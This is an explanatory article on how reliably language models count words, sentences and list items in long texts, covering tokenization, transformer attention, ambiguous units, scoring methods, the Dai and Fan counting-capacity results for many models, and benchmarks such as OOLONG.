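# Can language models reliably count and keep track of words, sentences and list items in long texts?

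## What does counting words, sentences or list items ask of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models, and much of the work people give them involves counting, such as writing an abstract of at most 250 words, finding the number of complaints in a file of customer emails, or picking out the third item on an agenda. A person counts by going through the text and adding one for each unit, which works at any length with a pencil to keep the tally. Language models have no such procedure built in, and models that do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning still miscount rows of identical letters. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) describes counting as one of the few remaining text tasks on which every model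 fails at some length.

### From text to tokens

A language model receives text as tokens rather than as letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens, which are often whole words but can also be parts of words, chunks of numbers or punctuation marks. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it in *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, with the ten-letter corpus A B D C A B E C A B. The algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, A B, and merges it into a new token, AB. It then repeats the search and merges C and AB into CAB. After tens of thousands of merges on a very large body of text, the vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and most English words have their own token.

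Each token has an ID number, and the model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each ID. The ID identifies the token's entry in the vocabulary and doesn't depend on where the token appears in the text. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), "cat" has the ID 5847. It would keep that ID whether it was the third word of a text or the three-hundredth.

The number of tokens also doesn't reliably indicate the number of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a 14-word English recipe sentence takes 18 tokens, while its 16-word Spanish version takes 33. The word "anyhow" is one token in the middle of a sentence but two when capitalized at the start. Counts vary between tokenizers too. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran one short English sentence through several tokenizers and got between 15 and 18 tokens; "antidisestablishmentarianism"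 took between 4 and 9. They call the common rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token an oversimplification, since the figure is 0.35 to 0.45 for words drawn at random from a dictionary.

So a model with a perfect record of how many tokens it had taken in would still not have the number of words. Sentences and list items are further off again, since a full stop may end a sentence or an abbreviation, and a comma may separate two items or sit inside one. (Tokens also hide the letters inside a word, which makes counting letters a problem of its own.)

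### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. According to *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more. For every token, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP block, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position.

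Attention is a weighted average. In simplified form, the result for token number *i* is

a_i = α_i1·v_1 + α_i2·v_2 + … + α_ii·v_i

where v_j is a vector computed from token *j* and the weight α_ij depends on how well token *j* matches what token *i* is, in effect, searching for. The sum stops at *i* because a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. A function called softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

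Because attention averages, its output may not reflect how many times a word appears. Suppose the last token of a prompt splits its attention equally among every "fig" in a list, and every "fig" contributes the same vector v. With three figs the result is ⅓v + ⅓v + ⅓v = v. With three hundred it is still v, whereas a sum would have grown with the number of figs. The number may leave traces elsewhere, such as in how much weight remains for other tokens, but the network has to learn in training to detect such a trace and turn it into a numeral.

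The forward pass also has no loop. A program that counts 300 items adds one 300 times, but a transformer processes all 300 in parallel through the same stack of layers. A longer list does not add layers, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, treats their number as a constant. Nothing in the design adds one for each item, so if a model has a counter, training has built it out of averages and MLP blocks.

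Attention takes an average, which is the same whatever order the tokens come in, so it also needs a positional encoding, a signal of where tokens are in the text. This signal is commonly based on how many tokens apart two tokens are, in a scheme called RoPE.

### Five tasks

"Counting" covers several jobs, and a model may manage one and fail another. Take this list: fig, plum, fig, pear, lime, fig, plum.

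| Task | Question or request | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | How many items are there in all? | 7 |
| Target count | How many times does "fig" occur? | 3 |
| Positional access | Which item is fourth? Which is second to last? Where is "lime"? | pear; fig; fifth |
| Aggregation | Which fruit occurs most often? | fig |
| Writing to a requested length | Write a list of seven fruits. | any list of seven |

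To count all the items in a text, a model has to find where each one ends and the next begins, but it can ignore what they say. Counting only certain items adds a test for each one. The test is trivial for the word "fig" but harder for negative reviews, where a wrong count may come from misjudging a review rather than losing count. Positional access requires matching a number to a particular item, so a model can get the total right and still be unable to name the fourth item. Aggregation, such as finding the most common item, tolerates more error than the other tasks. If a list has more figs than plums, a model that wrongly estimates four figs and two plums still identifies the more common fruit.

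Writing to a requested length is the reverse of counting a given text, since the model must keep track of its own output and stop in time. In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) take these two tasks from research on how children learn numbers, where counting a set is called "how many" and producing a requested number of items is called "give N". Children need several years to master both, and they find "give N" harder.

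It also matters whether the items differ. Someone who jots down "four so far" partway through the mixed list can find the place again, because the fourth item is the pear. The row "fig, fig, fig, fig, fig, fig, fig" also has seven items, but nothing distinguishes the fourth fig from the fifth. Dai and Fan chose identical items for this reason. Every item adds one to the total, but no item records the total, and a note made on the way cannot be matched to its place in the row. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), a study of five small open models, compares a row of the word "apple" with a row of up to twenty different words (dog, cat, car and so on). In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, the uniform sequences were slightly harder, mostly when the model had to count a given list.

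### Answering at once, in writing, or with a program

An immediate answer is one that a model gives without writing anything else first. Researchers usually get one by instructing the model to answer directly and limiting the length of its reply. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* requests only the number and limits the reply to 16 tokens. The limit is 300 tokens for written reasoning, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer.

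A model that answers immediately with one token has to do the whole count in a single pass through its layers. When it writes "1 fig, 2 plum, 3 fig" instead, each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the number of steps can grow with the list, and the model can use attention to read the latest number from the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with such intermediate tokens are strictly more powerful than those without. Whether a given model uses them well on a given list has to be tested.

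The wording of a prompt does not always determine which kind of answer a test measures. Hou and colleagues told models to count with visible markers, to count only "in your mind", or not to count at all, and in a fourth condition did not mention counting. But some models write out reasoning before they reply, regardless of the form the reply is supposed to take. Dai and Fan point out that Gemini 3.7 Flash does this, and that an error in its final number may therefore have started in the reasoning text.

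A model can also write a short program to do the counting, which a computer then runs. For example, the program might split a list at its commas and return the number of pieces. The arithmetic is exact at any length, but the answer can still be wrong if the model makes mistakes when retyping the text for the program, or if the program's rule for splitting doesn't match what the user meant by an item.

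### Ambiguous units

That second problem exists even without language models, since ordinary programs give different word counts for the same text. A program that splits at spaces finds 4 words in the sentence "It doesn't run out-of-the-box." The default rules of the Unicode Consortium (2025), which maintains the international standard for encoding text, keep "doesn't" whole but break at hyphens, so they give 7. The Penn Treebank standard, which linguists use for annotated English text, splits "doesn't" into "does" and "n't" but keeps hyphenated words together, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. That gives 5 words, or 6 if the full stop counts as a word.

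Numbers also make it unclear what counts as a word. The Unicode rules treat "32.3" as one word, the Penn Treebank splits "$10" into two, and a large number in a Spanish text may contain a space. Chinese has no spaces between words, and the textbook's example sentence (*Yao Ming reaches the finals*) has 3 words by one standard and 5 by another.

Even a simple list can be counted in more than one way. If a list has seven entries but only four kinds of fruit, the answer to "How many fruits are in the list?" could be seven or four. Hou and colleagues gave up on asking models for lists of different words, partly because their script could not correctly count replies with items such as "ice cream".

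Sentences are hard to count mainly because full stops also end abbreviations. *Adaptive Sentence Boundary Disambiguation* cites a 1989 count in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, in which about 90% of full stops ended a sentence, 10% ended an abbreviation, and 0.5% did both. Programs that split text into sentences therefore use lists of abbreviations, but these can cause errors of their own. The list in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of conference papers, has 32 abbreviations, including "no" and "fig", so a sentence ending in either word would be joined to the next. Small differences of this kind add up. *SpeedRead* (2013) describes a splitter that follows the same rules as an established Stanford tool, but on one collection of Reuters news it produced 7.8 million sentences, while the Stanford tool produced 8.2 million.

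Quotations and headings are harder, because there the dispute is about what a sentence is. Suppose a note has the heading *Fruit delivery* on a line of its own, and under it the text:

> The figs came at noon. "Are they ripe?" Ana asked.

Most readers would count two sentences, because they skip the heading and treat the quoted question as part of the sentence about Ana. The Unicode default rules give four, because they break after every paragraph, including the heading, and between the question mark and the capital A of "Ana". The rule in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* gives three when applied to the note as it stands. It also breaks after the question, but it needs punctuation to end a sentence, so the heading merges with the first line. Each of these counts is defensible. If Dr. Silva had asked the question, the Unicode rules would also have broken after "Dr." and given five, which is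 a mistake. The Unicode Consortium warns that plain text does not contain enough information to find sentence boundaries properly.

A sentence-counting test partly measures whether the model and the examiner define a sentence the same way. This is one reason researchers who want to isolate counting prefer rows of single letters or single-token words.

### Scoring

Exact match, the strictest score, treats 198 and 12 as equally wrong answers for a list of 200 items. Tolerance scoring accepts any answer within a stated margin, so a margin of 5%, for example, would include 198. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the answer and the truth. These measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always answers one too low has an exact-match accuracy of zero and a mean error of 1, while a model that is right nine times out of ten and misses by 100 on the tenth has an accuracy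 of 90% and a mean error of 10.

Hou and colleagues report both accuracy and mean error, which are more informative together than either is alone. Across three sizes of Meta's Llama model, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from about 0.10 to 0.24 and mean error fell from over 200 to around 70. The true numbers in these tests ran only from 10 to 100, so even the largest model was often far off. The best commercial models also missed the exact number in many conditions, but they were reasonably close.

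Requested lengths are often tested even more loosely. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as to write in more than 400 words. Replies of 401 and 900 words both pass, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can write 400 words on request.

For long lists, Dai and Fan propose a single figure called the counting capacity, which is the list length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. They ask for the count at every length, mark each reply right or wrong, and find the length that best separates a range with a success rate above one half from a range with a rate below it. A model that was right 60% of the time up to 50 items and 20% of the time beyond would have a capacity of 50, but it would still miscount lists of 40 four times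 in ten.

The figure also applies only to the format tested. One leading model in their study could count the letter *a* up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. Calling a model reliable at counting therefore means little without stating the length, format and error rate. A novelist who asks for 800 words will not mind getting 820, but someone reconciling 800 invoices needs an exact count.

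## How many identical items can a model count?

In the largest test of this kind so far, Dai and Fan gave 205 language models rows of identical letters to count. The revised version of their study, from November 2026, lists a counting capacity for each model. Half of these capacities are 50 or lower, and the highest is 627. Many of the models accept inputs of a million tokens, while 50 letters with their commas take up roughly 100 tokens.

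### From a row of letters to a capacity

In each request, Dai and Fan told the model to count exactly and reply with only one integer, then asked how many times "a" occurs in the sequence that followed (a, a, a, a and so on). The models had no tools, so they could not run a program to count. Dai and Fan started with a single letter and increased the length, sending one request per length. They marked a reply without a number as wrong.

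The length at which the first error occurs is a poor summary of such a record, because a first error is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of the 296 scans (the study tested many models twice, with written reasoning on and off), the model gave an exact answer for at least one row longer than the one it first got wrong. The first error also depends on how closely spaced the tested lengths are. When Dai and Fan kept only every fifth length, the first error came 12 lengths later on average, while the fitted capacity typically moved by 2.

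So they fit two success rates to the whole record: p₁, above one half, for lengths up to some cut, and p₂, below one half, for the lengths beyond it. Suppose a scan covers *n* lengths and the cut comes after the *k*-th, with c₁ exact answers up to the cut and c₂ after it. The best estimates are then p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and the log-likelihood of the record is

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

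The counting capacity is the cut with the highest ℓ. Suppose a model gets lengths 1 to 10 right except 7, and lengths 11 to 20 wrong except 16. A cut after 10 gives success rates of 9/10 and 1/10, and ℓ is −6.5. A cut after 6, just before the first error, gives 6/6 and 4/14, and ℓ is −8.4. The later cut fits better, so the capacity is 10. With a single success rate of one half for all 20 lengths, ℓ is −13.9. Dai and Fan accept a cut only if its ℓ exceeds the single-rate ℓ by more than ln *n*, which is 3.0 here.

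The two rates also need to be on opposite sides of 50%. Otherwise, the fit could place the cut where accuracy drops from 100% to 95%, and a small loss of reliability would look like the limit of counting.

A scan therefore continues past a single wrong answer, until the fit finds a cut beyond which the success rate is significantly below one half. Wrong answers ended 256 scans in this way. Most of the others stopped because the model repeatedly used up its output allowance without giving a number, and the study reports only a lower bound for those.

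Knowing a row's length only roughly helps a model little under this scoring. A model that guessed at random among the four most likely numbers at every length would have less than a one in a thousand chance of producing a false capacity of 49.

### What changed since the first version

In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan tested 126 models with a more lenient method. They picked 16 random lengths within 20% of a midpoint and moved on to longer rows if the average error stayed below 5% of that midpoint. At a midpoint of 2,000 letters, a model could be off by almost 100 on average and still pass.

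A later version, *Language models fail at extended rule following*, used the same method and put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 2,176. Exact scoring puts it at 580 or 627, depending on whether written reasoning is on. Switching to exact scoring also lowers OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 608 to about 200 but raises Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 352 to 518, so figures from one method cannot be converted to the other.

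The revised study also makes a narrower claim. The May version concluded that no language model can do basic counting or reliably follow simple learned rules. The revision adds control tasks in which the same models carry out several hundred steps of other procedures, and it limits the claim to running values that a model cannot tie to a particular place in the input.

### Capacities by model

Four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, from version 4 to version 4.6, had the highest capacities, between 573 and 627. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed at 518. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 with written reasoning and 92 without. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, had the lowest capacity, at 2.

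Newer models do not consistently count higher than the ones they replace. For models the study tested both with and without written reasoning, the table shows the capacity without it.

| Company | Older model | Capacity | Newer model | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | Claude Opus 5 | 179 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 320 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 208 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 |
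| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 102 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 100 | Grok 4.6 | 226 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 76 | Kimi K3 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 |

The Opus line fell from 618 to 158 between versions 4.6 and 4.7. Because the price stayed the same, Dai and Fan infer that Anthropic had not replaced a large model with a smaller and cheaper one. An unchanged price is weak evidence, since a company can change what it serves without changing the price. The catalogue ends with Claude Fable 5, the GPT-5.6 series and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and its results are so irregular that their successors could count much further or less far.

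Across all companies, the median context window has grown much faster than the median capacity. The median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023, 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. From 2023 to 2026 it rose 1.6-fold, while the median context window grew about 80-fold, from 12,288 tokens to a million. The 2023 medians are uncertain, though, because they are based on only four models. From 2024, which has 22 models, to 2026, the median capacity doubled and the median context window grew about eightfold.

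Larger models tend to count further. For the 103 models with a public parameter count, the rank correlation between size and capacity is 0.69 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Where both figures are public, capacity correlates much more strongly with the total number of parameters (0.65) than with the number used per token (0.16). The trend has clear exceptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion parameters, reached 101, while Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, reached only 54.

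### What the errors look like

Past its capacity, a model is often wrong by a wide margin. In the May experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000 past its limit, for rows nowhere near those lengths. Wrong answers from all the models clustered at multiples of 10 and 100, and 500 was the most common wrong answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B made its first mistake at 27 letters. Beyond that it answered 60 for rows of many different lengths, and later 100.

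Dai and Fan's later data show accuracy falling over a short range of lengths, though in May they had described the drop as a sudden collapse. They scanned ten models five times each, pooled the results and measured the range over which accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Its median width was 26 lengths, about a tenth of the capacity. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell abruptly, between 205 and 216 letters, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell more gradually, between 93 and 134.

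Older models already favored common numbers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should make no difference. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of 1 to 100 characters or words to count, with 30 lists of each length. In one example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also counted 29 letters as 30.

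Small numbers are both more common and easier to count to, so McCoy and colleagues had to separate the two effects. When GPT-4 counted characters in a row, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how often the correct number occurs in a large sample of web text, and 0.76 with the size of the number. For lists of words, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.70. To keep the average size equal, the researchers also compared numbers that are much more common than a close neighbour with the numbers just above and below them. Accuracy was again much higher for the common numbers.

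GPT-4 could have produced this result without counting 30 letters any better than 29. A model that loses count and answers 30 by default will be right whenever the row has 30 letters. Dai and Fan's catalogue lists GPT-4's capacity as 46, which suggests that more than half of the lengths in the 2023 experiment were too long for it to count, although the prompts differed.

Some models also fail to reply with one integer as instructed, which happened in 8.6% of the 45,287 replies in the catalogue scans. More than half of these failures were blank replies, mostly because the model had used up its output allowance before answering. In about a third, the model counted step by step in its reply, and in a few it copied the row back. The failures are concentrated in rows longer than the model's counting capacity, including in models with written reasoning switched off. Losing count may therefore make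 a model less likely to follow the requested format, though the blank replies provide little evidence about this.

### Off by exactly one hundred

Gemini 3.7 Flash makes stranger errors. In one scan its capacity was 367, and 32 of its 47 wrong answers past that point were exactly 100 too low. Only 9 of its 56 answers past the capacity were right, but 49 had the right last digit, far more than random guessing would produce. Gemini seems to have kept track of its place within each hundred but lost a whole hundred. Gemma 4 26B, which answered immediately, made a similar but smaller error. Its most common wrong answer was exactly 10 too low.

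One possible cause is that a model reaches the right count but writes the wrong first digit. To test this, Dai and Fan repeated the scans with three other answer formats: English words, four separate digits with leading zeros (0 1 4 2), and the last digit alone. Two of the nine models tested did not stick to the formats. For the other seven, the capacity with words was between 0.80 and 1.28 times the capacity with ordinary numerals, with a median ratio of 1.00. The other two formats didn't change capacity in a consistent direction either.

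Gemini still often answered exactly 100 too low when the answer format changed. When asked to write the number in words, it answered "one hundred ninety-seven" for a row of 297, and 31 of its 62 errors were exactly 100 too low. When it wrote the digits separately, 42 of its 58 errors were 100 too low. When it had to give only the last digit, it was right for 233 of 240 rows, up to a length of 479.

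So Gemini does not drop the hundred when it writes out its answer, but it may still do so in its written reasoning, which has a median length of about 1,800 tokens. Dai and Fan have not yet been able to test whether a model that answers immediately would drop hundreds in the same way, because none of those in the comparison could count to several hundred.

### Other symbols and separators

Dai and Fan tested how 16 models from seven companies respond to changes in the letter or the separator, which leave the task the same for a person. They used eleven kinds of row, varying first the repeated item (other Latin letters, a double letter, Greek letters and Chinese characters) and then the separator. Each figure in this selection comes from a single scan.

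| Model | a, commas | α, commas | a, spaces | a, section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 101 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

The section sign cut the capacity to a third or less in five of the 16 models and made almost no difference in three others, including Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some changes affected only one model. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick could count up to 55 single letters but only up to 5 copies of "aa".

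The data give little support to the idea that the tokenizer lowers capacity by splitting unusual symbols into more tokens, which makes the row longer for the model. Differences in tokens per item explain about 1% of the variation within each model. For one model, the section sign adds only a tenth of a token per item but removes three quarters of the capacity. Dai and Fan also ran a second group of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on their own computer. Separating the letters with spaces instead of commas halved the tokens per item but lowered the capacity of all six models.

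Dai and Fan also analyzed the sources of variation in capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the panel of 16, differences between models account for 76.6% of the variation and differences between kinds of row for 5.6%. The remaining 17.8% combines chance variation between scans with the ways particular models react to particular rows. The models also rank in roughly the same order for each kind of row.

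These shares depend on which models are compared. Typical capacities across the whole panel range from 12 to 295, which makes the model's share large. Among the six open-weight models, whose typical capacities range from 27 to 75, the model accounts for 38.5% and the kind of row for 29.8%. Changing the separator could easily reverse the order of two similar models.

### How far the figures can be trusted

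The catalogue has only one scan for each model and setting, but repeated scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%. Five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash gave capacities of 290, 346, 370, 386 and 394, while five scans of Claude Sonnet 5 ranged only from 91 to 100. The catalogue's confidence intervals are much narrower than the spread between scans (316 to 329 for Claude Fable 5, for example) because they cover only the uncertainty in locating the cut within one record. Gemini 3.7 Flash (352) therefore may not really count further than Claude Fable 5 (317), but the gap between Fable and Claude Sonnet 5 (89) is far too large to be chance.

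Some differences within the study are larger than 30%. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a capacity of 102 in the catalogue and 60 in the comparison of symbols, for the same row of letters and commas. The corresponding capacities for Gemma 4 26B are 83 and 46.

Because of this variation, one of the study's results did not replicate. In a single scan, Gemini 3.7 Flash seemed to lose about a third of its capacity when it had to apply a rule to a row of digits at the same time. When Dai and Fan repeated the experiment five times, its average capacity was slightly higher with the extra task than without it.

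Most of the models also run on company servers, where outsiders cannot see hidden instructions or how the text is processed before it reaches the model. Two models in Dai and Fan's tests appeared to give blank answers because the provider's server returned an error whenever the instruction restricted the form of the reply. Both models answered counting questions normally without that restriction.

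A more basic objection is that nobody needs a model to count 300 copies of the letter *a*. Dai and Fan accept that the task is artificial and say they designed it that way. This design isolates counting, but it also means the result may not carry over to tasks where the items differ.

A counting capacity of 89 doesn't mean that a model loses track of every procedure after 89 steps. In the revised study, Claude Sonnet 5 followed a chain of links from word to word for 299 steps before its accuracy broke down, more than three times its counting capacity. It also kept a running total through all 320 additions and subtractions in a list without a mistake. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with a counting capacity of 115, worked through 320 steps of a small state machine with 97% accuracy. In each of these tasks, every step has its own piece of text that the model can find again.

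Ordinary lists, however, also contain items that should not be counted, which can make counting harder. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which writes out reasoning before it answers, could still count up to 326 occurrences of a digit scattered among other digits, close to its capacity of 352 for identical letters. But when Dai and Fan had the six open-weight models answer immediately how often one item occurred in a mixed sequence, the models were right only 10% to 48% of the time, even though every correct answer was far below their capacity for identical items.

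## Can models count words, sentences and records in ordinary text?

Unlike counting a row of identical letters, counting in ordinary text requires a model to decide what to count. This is true whether it is counting one particular word, the complaints among 500 customer emails or the events in a conversation.

### Several words at once

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, gave models paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked how often each of 1, 3 or 6 given words occurs in them. The given words were always the most frequent ones in the paragraph, and the models were told to think step by step before answering. The text is in lower case with a space around every word, which gives a word the same tokens wherever it appears. The researchers set the minimum paragraph size to 50 or 150 but do not name the unit.

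Each score covers 20 paragraphs with five attempts at each, and a model gets credit for a paragraph if any of the five attempts is right. Researchers call this measure pass@5. These are the scores for the larger paragraphs:

| Model | 1 word | 3 words | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI o1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 55% | 35% |
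| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 15% | 5% |

The smaller paragraphs were easier, and GPT-4o reached 75% on them even when it had to count six words. But o1 fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in paragraphs with a minimum size of 2,000.

Malek and colleagues suggest that models have trouble keeping several tallies at once, and that small errors add up as the number of steps grows. Each extra word should be at least as easy to count on its own as the first, because the test uses the most frequent words and the second to sixth occur no more often than the first.

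However, pass@5 also makes counting a single word look easier than it is. Suppose a model counts any one word correctly 64% of the time, independently of its other counts. With one word to count, the probability that at least one of five attempts is right is 1 − 0.36⁵, or 99%. With six words, only 0.64⁶ = 6.9% of attempts get every count right, so the probability that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.931⁵, or 30%. GPT-4o scored 100% with one word and 30% with six, so a model that often miscounts a single word could have produced both results. For three words the same calculation gives 78%, but GPT-4o scored only 50%. That gap may reflect a real difficulty with keeping several counts at once, but with 20 paragraphs the margin of error is about 23 percentage points.

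### The most common words in a long list

A second test on words only required models to compare frequencies. In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) present ONERULER, a benchmark in 26 languages. In one of its tasks, models read a numbered list of words, up to 128,000 tokens long, and name the ten most common. In the easy version, each of those ten words occurs 30 times and every other word occurs 3 times. In the hard version, the ten words occur 20 times each and the others 10 times each.

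The task doesn't require exact counts. In the easy version, a model could misjudge every frequency by as much as 13 and still pick the right ten words. Yet the models averaged only 36.4% in English, and in the hard version they were almost never right. Many replies contained only some of the ten words. Errors of one or two cannot explain the low score in the easy version, so the models either lost count badly or never kept a tally for each word. OpenAI's o3-mini reached its limit of 10,000 output tokens before answering on almost every list, and Kim and colleagues excluded these cases from the accuracy figures.

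All of these models are old, and newer ones do better. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, ran GPT-5.4 on RULER, the English benchmark from which ONERULER takes the easy version of this task. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.954 over RULER's 13 tasks even with documents of 320,000 tokens. The paper gives no separate GPT-5.4 score for common words, but simple arithmetic sets a minimum. If GPT-5.4 had been perfect on the other twelve tasks, it would still have needed about 0.40 on this one to reach that average. (The sample has only five questions per task, so this is a rough figure.)

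Another benchmark, Counting-Stars, tests retrieval more than counting, despite its name. It scatters statements about numbers of stars through a long text and asks models to list those numbers.

### What a 1% error rate does to a total

With records such as emails, a model can also put an item in the wrong category. Suppose a model classifies each of 500 emails correctly with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, and then adds up its results without a mistake. The probability that all 500 classifications are right is

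0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

or about 1 in 150. On average, five emails end up in the wrong category. To have an even chance of getting all 500 right, the model would need an error rate of about 0.14% per email.

The total can still be exact, because opposite errors cancel. A missed complaint lowers the total by one, and an ordinary email that the model takes for a complaint raises it by one. The total is right whenever the two kinds of error are equally frequent:

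P(exact total) = Σⱼ P(j missed complaints) × P(j false complaints)

If 250 of the emails are complaints, both kinds of error are equally likely. The chance of no errors is 0.7%, of one error of each kind 4.2%, of two of each 6.6% and of three of each 4.6%. Adding the remaining cases in which the errors cancel out brings the chance of a correct total to 18.4%. That is about 28 times the chance of getting every email right. The model's total is within 5 of the true one about 98% of the time.

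Errors cancel out less when one category is rare, so a model that is equally accurate on every email tends to overcount the rare category. If only 50 of the 500 emails are complaints, the model misses half a complaint on average but wrongly adds 4.5 from the other 450 emails. Its average total is then 54 instead of 50, and the probability of an exact total falls to 3.2%.

Assuming that the errors are independent is also optimistic. A model that mistakes politely worded complaints for praise will do so repeatedly, and each of those errors lowers the total. Even an exact total does not mean that the model found the right emails, which matters if someone is going to answer each complaint.

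### Classifying and totalling in Oolong

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how much of the error comes from classification and how much from totalling. The benchmark has a synthetic part and a part based on real conversations.

For the synthetic part, the researchers took ten existing collections of short texts that people had already sorted into categories, such as news items by topic, film reviews by sentiment, and sentences by formality. They used eight collections for testing and two for development. They joined many texts from one collection into a single long input and gave each text a date and a user ID, but left out its category. An input of 128,000 tokens can hold roughly 2,500 app reviews or 330 film reviews.

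Some questions cover the whole input, such as which category is most common or how many texts belong to a given category. Others restrict the count to certain users or dates, or ask in which month one category first overtook another. The prompt states the total number of texts, so a model only has to count the texts a question asks about or compare such counts.

A numerical answer scores 0.75 to the power of its error, so an answer off by one earns 0.75 and an answer off by ten earns 0.06. Under this rule, the model in the example with 250 complaints would average about 0.65 on that question while giving the exact total only 18% of the time. The penalty depends on the absolute error, so reporting 990 instead of 1,000 also earns 0.06. If a model's relative error stays the same, its score on such questions will fall as the input grows. All other answers must match exactly.

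The table shows average scores, out of 100, for some of the models in the current version of the study.

| Model | Synthetic, 8K tokens | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | Real, 55K | Real, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
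| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

Every model in the table does worse on longer inputs, partly because some questions go unanswered. In a sample of DeepSeek R1's replies to the synthetic questions, 56% contained no answer, often because the model had used up its output limit labelling the texts one by one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached its output limit on 64% of the questions at 256,000 tokens. At that length, GPT-5.2 often declined to answer. It attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 may be better at counting than GPT-5, or it may have attempted easier questions.

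To separate classification from totalling, Bertsch and colleagues ran a version of the synthetic test with the correct category written next to every text, so the models only had to find the relevant entries and add them up. The four models tested scored 0.8 to 10.9 points higher. The labels did not consistently help more on longer inputs, as they should have if misclassified texts were piling up as in the email example. The small GPT-5-nano didn't gain more than GPT-5 either. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding and totalling the entries.

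This conclusion holds for texts that are easy to classify. Before building the inputs, the researchers removed every text that two weaker models both misclassified, which was less than 1% of each collection. Ordinary collections, such as a company's emails, aren't screened this way, so classification will probably account for a larger share of the error when they include texts like ambiguous complaints or sarcastic reviews.

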